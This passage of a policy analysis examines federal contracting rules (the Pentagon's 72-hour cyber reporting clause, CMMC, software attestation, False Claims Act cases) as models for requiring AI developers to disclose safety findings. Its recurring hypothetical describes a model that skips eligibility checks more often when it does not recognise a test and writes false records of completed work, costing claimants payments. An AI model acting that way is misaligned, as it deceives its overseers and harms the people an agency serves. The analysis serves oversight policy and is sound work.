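Incident reports cover only the attacks that contractors notice. The clause also requires contractors to meet a NIST security standard with 110 requirements, and for years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to assess their own compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one or more for each requirement it does not meet, so its score can be negative.

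The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check these claims. *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, by Feder, Grilli and colleagues, reports that it would eventually cover an estimated 338,000 entities, 230,000 of them small businesses. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts in November 2025, and outside assessors were to start checking many of the companies with sensitive information a year later.

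Few companies were ready. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), a vendor's blog post that urged contractors to hurry, put the certified share at 1.4%. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026), citing the Small Business Administration, reported only about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small firms. The agency estimated that each certification would cost $593,800 for a small business that needed an outside assessor.

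On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, saying compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026) kept the 72-hour clause, the self-assessments and some government-led checks. In September a class deviation ordered contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said "compliance doesn't equal security" and described certification as a check at one point in time.

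After the suspension, 78.2% of respondents to a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin said they were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin has an interest in that result, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to respond. Only 23.3% of the main contractors surveyed said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Private contracts can apparently keep a government requirement in force for a while after officials stop enforcing it.

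### The software attestation form

The civilian scheme grew out of a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. In September 2022, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to obtain an attestation, a signed statement of compliance, from software producers before using certain products. A companion memorandum, M-23-16, followed. The White House approved a common government-wide form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*.

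Vendors used CISA's form to attest that they followed secure development practices drawn from a NIST framework. Agencies learned how a vendor claimed to work, but not what flaws it had found. There appears to be no public count of the vendors that signed, so it is hard to judge how well the scheme met even its own goals.

The Trump administration first withdrew a Biden directive to write the attestation process into the FAR (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded both memoranda by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Vought criticised the old policy's "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The new four-paragraph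 memorandum lets each agency decide whether to use the form (Morrison Foerster, *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

Some in the industry did not find the form a burden. Steve Lipner, executive director of the software security group SAFECode, wrote that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying framework's requirements. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he complained mainly that OMB had chosen only some of the framework's practices. His argument is less reassuring for small vendors without such a programme.

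The common attestation form was compulsory for less than two years, partly because it was never added to the FAR. The Pentagon's 72-hour reporting duty is in a regulation and in signed contracts, and it remained in force when the certification programme built on it was suspended. The disclosure terms in M-26-04 are more like the attestation form, since a later OMB director could rescind the memorandum as quickly as Vought withdrew the form.

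### How the government enforces these terms

The 72-hour clause sets no penalty of its own, so the government relies on remedies that apply to contracts generally. It can withhold payment, terminate the contract for default, or exclude the company from future awards. The False Claims Act can cost a company much more, because the government can recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. A contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking an important contract term may be liable even if its product works.

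Two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million in the largest cybersecurity settlement under that law so far. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they billed for work between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they did not meet the required standard. Consultants had told ILC in 2018 and again in 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of the required protections. The government calculated that its scores would have been -59 and 21 out of 110. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC did not admit liability and that its parent company said it had resolved the problems before settling.

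Smaller settlements followed the same pattern. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over cybersecurity requirements in a defence contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). The contractor Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million and received credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

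According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases settled since the Justice Department began its cyber-fraud initiative in 2021. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. ILC's former security director, who said the company had ignored his internal warnings, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement.

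Seventeen settlements in five years is few for so many contractors, and settlements don't show how common violations are. The ILC case concerned missing protections and assessments, and the government did not allege that ILC had hidden a breach. The case is therefore better evidence that companies pay for failing to meet a security standard than that they pay for missing a 72-hour reporting deadline.

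For AI vendors, the False Claims Act would matter most where a contract requires a specific disclosure and makes it a condition of payment. The "material" label in M-26-04 would help the government show that the missing information affected its decision to pay. The 90-day certificate in S. 5601 would give the government a specific statement to prove false, which would be much easier than proving that a promise of "reasonable efforts" was false.

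### What carries over to safety findings

The reporting route is the easiest part of the Pentagon's clause to reuse. An AI version could require the developer to report directly to CAISI and give the integrator only a report number. Palantir and other integrators would then not have to explain failures in models they did not build. The government could also warn other agencies and developers about a failure without naming the company that reported it. The duty to preserve evidence would become a duty to keep the relevant logs and the exact model version, which CAISI would need to reproduce a failure.

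The cost objection that stopped outside assessments is weaker for frontier developers. Officials would have to check perhaps a dozen companies instead of many thousands, and $593,800 is about 0.06% of the $1 billion in AI research spending that S. 5601 uses as a threshold. Finding qualified assessors would still be difficult. Security assessors had 110 requirements to check, but nobody has agreed on a comparable list for judging whether a model reports its own work honestly.

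The discovery of a breach is usually a dated event, and the Pentagon's website lists what a contractor's report must contain. A research result has no such obvious date of discovery. Suppose researchers run 12 trials that the model does not recognise as tests and see it skip a check in one. That would happen about one time in nine even if the true rate were only 1 in 100, so they could reasonably treat it as noise. Skipped checks in 8 of 100 such trials would be very unlikely at that rate. The researchers would have discovered the problem somewhere between those two results, and a developer that wanted to delay its report could keep asking for more trials.

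Even in cybersecurity, contractors struggle to tell what the rules cover. Small defence suppliers told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the Pentagon marks sensitive information inconsistently, so they sometimes protect whole sets of files when only a few need it, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. One witness said the Pentagon's own task force had found that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing the cost of this protection. An AI clause would also need to specify which results vendors must disclose. For example, it could require disclosure when a model fails at least twice as often when it does not recognise a test as when it does, over a minimum number of trials.

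The ILC case adds to the worry that reporting duties discourage testing, because the consultants' warnings helped the government argue that the company knew about its weaknesses. The government could use an AI developer's internal test results in the same way. Defence contractors can't safely avoid this by not looking for weaknesses, because the rules require them to assess themselves, and the government also accused ILC of failing to do that. A clause that covered only known AI failures would let developers avoid reporting by not testing, unless it also required a minimum amount of testing.

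### The example finding under a clause like the Pentagon's

The Pentagon's clause would not cover the benefits agency's incident, because the agency is civilian and the false records are on its own systems. The clause probably would not cover the same incident on a defence contractor's unclassified servers either. The definition of a cyber incident does not mention an intruder, so the Pentagon could argue that a model writing false entries over a network has an adverse effect on information, but the rest of the clause is clearly about attacks.

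If the agency's contract instead had an AI version of the cybersecurity clause that covered false records of completed work, the developer would have to report to CAISI within 72 hours of its engineer finding the case files. It would also have to keep the logs and the older model for at least 90 days, so CAISI could run the same lists of checks itself even if the developer had already replaced the model.

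The result would be reportable if the clause included the numerical trigger, because 8 skipped checks in 100 is more than twice 1 in 100. Suppose the developer certified that it had no unreported results of this kind, and a researcher who knew the certification was false sued under the False Claims Act. If the government lost $500,000 and recovered double, as it did from ILC, the developer would pay $1 million. At the ILC whistleblower's rate, the researcher would receive about $180,000.

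An agency could require the developer to sign an attestation, modelled on the software form, that it trains its models to keep accurate records, but the agency would not learn how the training works or whether it succeeds.

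## What limits a disclosure clause

The Pentagon's 72-hour clause mainly protects defence information, so the duty to report is easy to justify. A clause covering safety findings would have to extend to research that the government did not pay for. It would face four obstacles: the limits of the President's authority, the preference for commercial terms, the protection of business secrets, and the small share of developers' income that comes from the government.

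### The President's power over contractors

A government-wide clause would probably begin with a presidential order. Such orders usually rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which aims to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying. The Act lets the President set policies he considers necessary to carry it out, provided they are consistent with it.

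Courts have had to decide how closely a policy must relate to economy and efficiency. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's wage and price standards for contractors. It required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the policy and those aims, and it interpreted economy and efficiency to cover the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys. Two years later the Fourth Circuit asked whether a policy was "reasonably related" to the same aims. It refused to apply anti-discrimination rules to companies that insured contractors' workers because it found the effect on federal costs too remote.

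Courts divided over the Covid-19 vaccine mandate that President Biden ordered for contractors' staff in 2021. The Sixth Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one, worried that a President's authority over contractors' employees would otherwise have no limit, according to Federal News Network's *Appeals court deals another blow to contractor vaccine mandate*. The Eleventh Circuit also ruled against it in 2022, reading the Act as a power to direct officials "as they carry out its specific provisions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. The Fifth Circuit ruled against it under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for an executive rule of great economic or political significance. Only the Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate, using the nexus test, according to the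 Yale Journal on Regulation. The court later vacated that decision as moot.

Courts disagreed on the same point again over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit majority in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024) treated "economy and efficiency" as a statement of purpose that gives the President no power of its own, as Holland & Knight (2024) explained. Three months later, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the wage in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025). It reasoned that Congress had authorized the President to carry out the statement of purpose, and that he could reasonably link better pay to better work.

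Under the nexus test, a disclosure clause would be easy to defend when the finding concerns the model an agency is buying. How often that model skips eligibility checks, for example, bears on its quality and suitability. The connection is weaker for findings about a model the developer has never released, or for a finding that the purchased model could help someone make a pathogen, which has little to do with how well it checks benefit claims. A duty to share a training method with competitors would be hardest to defend. It might eventually let the government buy better models, but that benefit is about as remote as the insurers' effect on federal costs.

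The narrower reading would cause more trouble, though perhaps less than it did for the vaccine mandate. An order telling agencies to find out how a product fails before they pay for it mostly tells officials how to do their own jobs. The major questions doctrine also fits poorly. In the minimum wage case, the Arizona trial judge thought the rule's economic impact was too small to trigger the doctrine, and a disclosure duty on perhaps a dozen developers would cost far less. Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a bill like S. 4656.

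Scholars disagree about whether the nexus test restrains a President at all. *A Missed Opportunity*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the test has no inherent limit and that federal buying has outgrown it. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President's Procurement Power* (2024) defends contractor rules as a broad and important tool despite the courts' growing scepticism. The Fourth Circuit's insurance case suggests that the test can constrain the government, at least when it can't explain how a condition affects what it buys.

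Competition law also limits a disclosure clause, because agencies may put restrictive conditions in a solicitation only as far as they need to. In January 2025 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims held that requiring union agreements on large construction projects unlawfully excluded companies able to do the work, according to Holland & Knight (2025). But in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026), where builders challenged the same policy in general rather than for a particular contract, the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that it could be lawful if officials faithfully used their power to grant exceptions, including when the rule would substantially reduce the number of bidders. A disclosure clause should include similar exceptions.

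### The 2026 order on diversity programmes

The March 2026 order on diversity programmes is the nearest recent model for a clause about a vendor's conduct. The Federal Register's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) justifies the order on the grounds that discriminatory programmes raise contractors' costs, which contractors pass on to the government. The contractor must give the agency whatever information and reports the agency requires to check compliance, including access to books and records, and must report a subcontractor's violations if they are "known or reasonably knowable".

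GSA put the clause into contracts for commercial products. Koses (2026), in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, told staff to insert it in nearly all contracts above the micro-purchase threshold and to pass it down to subcontractors at every tier. If an existing contractor refused the change, the contracting officer was to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs and whether to end it. GSA could not enforce the full reporting duty at once because OMB must first approve new requests to collect information from the public. Until OMB approved the request, officers could demand only existing records, and only in individual investigations. An AI disclosure clause would probably face the same wait.

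In October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson of the federal court in Maryland declined to block the order. According to National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'* (2026), he reasoned that it forbids only intentional discrimination, which federal law already prohibits. That reasoning offers limited help to a disclosure clause, because no general federal law requires a developer to share its safety findings.

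Judge Abelson also read the order as covering only work under the contract that contains the clause, and said that punishing a company for conduct or speech outside that contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation". A disclosure clause with the same wording would miss nearly all laboratory research. The drafter could avoid this by attaching the duty to the product instead of the work, so that the contractor must report what it knows about the model it supplies, regardless of when it learned this or who paid for the research. The question would then be whether the agency is getting what it paid for.

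The plaintiffs challenging EO 14398 dropped their case on 28 October (National Law Review, *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*, 2026). In a separate suit that is still pending, a coalition of states argues that officials put the order into effect without the notice and comment that procurement law requires (National Law Review, *Federal Contractor DEI Ban Under Fire Again*, 2026). GSA also issued its language-model clause by class deviation, so a win for the states could slow the quickest route to a disclosure clause.

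Calling a disclosure "material" in the contract may also do little to establish that it is. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against grant terms that made recipients agree in advance that breaking anti-discrimination law was material to payment. The majority said that courts must decide materiality from the facts. A disclosure clause would therefore be stronger if it explained why a failure rate affects the decision to buy.

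### Compelled speech

A developer could argue that a duty to report its findings compels it to speak, and that the government may not require it to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a contract. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2013, when it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that control the recipient's speech outside the funded programme.

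A customer that asks how a product fails is specifying what it is buying, and a failure rate is a fact rather than a statement of belief. The objection would be stronger if the clause required the developer to publish the finding under its own name, or to give an opinion on a contested matter such as whether its research endangers the country. The clause should therefore be limited to measurements, and the government should handle any publication.

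Officials could still misuse the clause. If a contracting officer cancelled a purchase because the developer's researchers had criticised the agency in public, that would look much like the retaliation Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

### Customary commercial terms

The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 limits the standard clauses in commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to those that a law or executive order requires and those consistent with ordinary commercial practice. A demand for unpublished test results would depart from that practice, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation has traditionally required a contracting officer to get a waiver for such a term.

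A presidential order avoids this difficulty because the 1994 law allows clauses that an order requires. In November 2025 GSA adopted a rewrite that removed 46 clauses and provisions from commercial buying, a cut of about 30%. Less than six months later it added the diversity clause, listing the source in its table as "EO" (executive order). The commercial preference therefore constrains an individual officer much more than a President, though a President's order would still depend on the 1949 Act.

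Developers already give every customer a system card for many models, so asking for the facts that belong in one departs less from custom than asking for laboratory notebooks. Customary practice can also change. If large banks or hospitals began insisting on reports of known failures, a federal agency could do the same without departing from custom.

Defence buyers can avoid the commercial rules by using an "other transaction" agreement. The usual statutes on technical data don't apply to these agreements either, so the Pentagon could even negotiate for a vendor's methods. But the Constitution and trade secret law still apply. Most civilian agencies also lack the authority to make these agreements, so an agency that pays benefits probably could not use one. When a company submits technical information in confidence while seeking such an agreement, the defence statute exempts it from freedom-of-information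 requests for five years. This helps the Pentagon get a finding but keeps the public from seeing it.

### Why a finding can stop at the agency

Suppose the developer in the benefits example gives the agency its test result. Whether anyone else learns of it depends on data rights, the Trade Secrets Act and the Freedom of Information Act.

Data rights depend mostly on who paid. Under the Pentagon's usual rules for technical data, the government may do as it likes with data from work it funded entirely. If both sides paid, it generally gets "government purpose" rights, usually for five years, which let it share the data for government work but not commercial use. If the company paid for everything, the government gets "limited" rights and can rarely release the data outside the government. Civilian rules are broadly similar. The government gets unlimited rights in most data first produced under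 the contract and limited rights in confidential data the company developed at its own expense. For commercial software, the government normally accepts the licence that other customers get.

The developer's result and its training method would both fall under limited rights if the usual rules applied. A commercial contract might not specifically address either. A JD Supra (2025) briefing on M-25-22 told contractors to expect negotiations over data rights, at least when the AI is not a commercially available product. Most chatbots that agencies buy from frontier developers are commercially available, so this advice may not apply to them.

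The agency may still send the result to CAISI, since limited rights generally allow use within the government, but no rule requires it to. Sending the result to another developer is much harder because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The penalties include up to a year in prison and loss of the job, so an official who is unsure whether disclosure is authorised has a strong reason to withhold the report.

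A regulation can sometimes supply the authority to release information over a developer's objection, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the regulation must rest on a grant of power from Congress and go through proper rulemaking. The agency in that case had skipped notice and comment, as a class deviation does, so GSA probably could not use a class deviation to authorise such a release.

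Members of the public could ask for the result under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption applies even when the public interest in disclosure is strong. The agency would normally notify the developer of the request and let it object. If the developer had supplied the result in a bid, another statute would usually block release unless the agency had written that part of the bid into the contract.

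The confidentiality promise in GSA's March draft would have helped exempt vendors' documents from disclosure that the law might otherwise have required.

The contract can change all of this, because the information belongs to the developer and the developer can agree to its release. One sentence would be enough: "The contractor agrees that the Government may give these findings to any federal agency and to other developers, and may publish them 90 days after receiving them." A developer that has signed this would struggle to claim later that it shared the result in confidence. The clause would work better if it divided each report into two parts. The first, which could be released, would describe the behaviour, the conditions that produce it and how often it occurs. The second would go only to CAISI and would contain the prompts and other evidence that might help someone defeat a safeguard.

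### What refusal would cost a developer

Spread over two years, the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards comes to $100 million a year. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that figure by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's at almost $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), citing unnamed sources. If these reports are right:

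- $100 million ÷ $65 billion is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue;
- $100 million ÷ $70 billion is about 0.14% of OpenAI's;
- OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, so the whole two-year ceiling equals roughly 25 hours of its revenue.

An August report put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion, which would raise its share to 0.25%. All three figures are extrapolations from recent sales, not audited annual revenue. Whichever is most accurate, losing one such award would barely affect either company.

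These percentages also suggest what the government could get in exchange. If rivals copied a developer's training method and it lost even 0.2% of $65 billion as a result, it would lose $130 million a year, more than the award could pay. Reporting how often a model skips a check would probably cause the developer some embarrassment and require a few staff. Vendors might therefore sign a clause limited to results and incidents, but one that demanded methods would be a bad bargain for them.

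Wider exclusion is a much stronger threat. Anthropic expected a lasting ban to cost it billions of dollars, while its Pentagon award was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic still refused to drop its two limits on use, so even that threat can fail when a company cares enough about the term. Blacklisting a company over a missing test report would also be disproportionate, and the courts might agree.

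Reputation could matter more than either sum. A developer that turned down a federal contract rather than disclose how its product fails would have to explain that decision to hospitals and banks considering the same product. The pressure to accept the clause would be greatest if competitors had already signed.

Sales through cloud companies complicate the bargaining, because the agency may have no contract with the developer. The cloud provider's federal business is usually worth far more than its sales of the developer's model, so it has a strong reason to accept the clause and press the developer to do the same. It could also replace that model in its government catalogue with a competitor's, with little loss. A developer that refused one clause might then lose every agency that buys through that provider. The diversity clause, which flows down even to commercial subcontractors, is a recent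 precedent for requiring the provider to pass the duty on.

### Testing less and writing less down

A duty to report findings makes it more expensive to look for them. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing a reportable flaw, and reporting the flaw would lose the developer a $20 million contract. The expected loss is $2 million, 40 times the price of the test. If the contract protected the developer from exclusion and a report cost it only $500,000 in repairs and staff time, the expected loss would fall to $50,000. Running the test would then have an expected total cost of $100,000, which a careful company might still pay.

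Frontier developers would still test their models, since they need tests to improve them and to keep much larger commercial customers. Any cuts would more likely be to optional tests that matter mainly to the government, such as whether a model behaves differently on real benefit files. Developers could also keep testing but record less. Researchers might discuss a failure without calculating its rate, or send the results to lawyers first in the hope of keeping them privileged. Recording less would also hurt developers, because researchers can't easily build on findings they didn't write down.

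The wording of a disclosure duty affects how much a company gains by not looking for problems. GSA's clause uses an actual-knowledge standard, so a contractor can avoid disclosure by not investigating. The diversity clause's "known or reasonably knowable" standard weakens that incentive because a contractor is also responsible for what it should have noticed. But vague standards invite disputes about what a reasonable developer would have tested. A short list of required tests, with a minimum number of trials for each, would settle most of those disputes. The developer could still skip any test not on the list, so CAISI would have to revise the list as models and research changed.

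### A clause that could survive

A clause that took account of these limits might read:

1. The contractor will tell CAISI and the contracting officer if a model supplied under this contract fails at the contracted work materially more often than its documents indicate, or at least twice as often when it does not recognise a test. This applies whoever paid for the research and whenever it took place.
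2. It will report known failures of this kind before award and new ones within seven days. It will report any failure that has harmed people the agency serves within 72 hours.
3. It will run the tests that CAISI lists for this kind of work and keep the records until the contract ends.
4. It need not hand over model weights, source code or training methods.
5. The government may share the findings with any federal agency and, without naming the contractor, with other developers. It may publish a summary after 90 days unless that would help someone defeat a safeguard.
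6. No agency will exclude the contractor from future work because of an honest and timely report. An agency may still stop using the model.
7. If another company trained the model, that company will sign these terms and report directly to CAISI.
8. The agency's head may waive any of these terms in writing if they would leave too few bidders or the agency does not need the information.

The clause would need a presidential order or a statute to get into commercial contracts across the government. It covers only the product being bought, which gives it the best chance under the nexus test, and the developer reports facts to its customer instead of making a public statement. Term 5 supplies in advance the consent that the Trade Secrets Act and the information exemption would otherwise require for each report.

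Under these terms the benefits agency would learn the result before it signed, or within a week if the developer's researchers found it afterwards. The 72 hours would start when the engineer found case files showing that claimants had lost payments. Other developers would hear that a model had skipped checks more often when it did not recognise that it was being tested, and could look for the same behaviour in their own. They might well guess which company trained it, since only about a dozen train such models.

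To stay within the legal limits, the clause must cover a narrow subject. It would not cover a finding that a model could help make a weapon, unless that finding bore on the contracted work, or models that the developer keeps for itself. S. 4656 would cover both for defence contractors. The waiver could also make the clause ineffective. In the construction case, the builders complained that officials never granted exceptions, but an agency in a hurry to buy AI might grant them every time.

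The clause also doesn't give the government the training method. The government could try to buy it separately, but if the developer expected to lose $130 million a year to rivals as a result, the price would exceed the $84 million annual budget that IFP proposed for all of CAISI. It would probably be cheaper to pay university researchers to develop an equivalent technique under a contract that gives the government unlimited rights in their work. They would know from the disclosed result what to fix and how to measure success.
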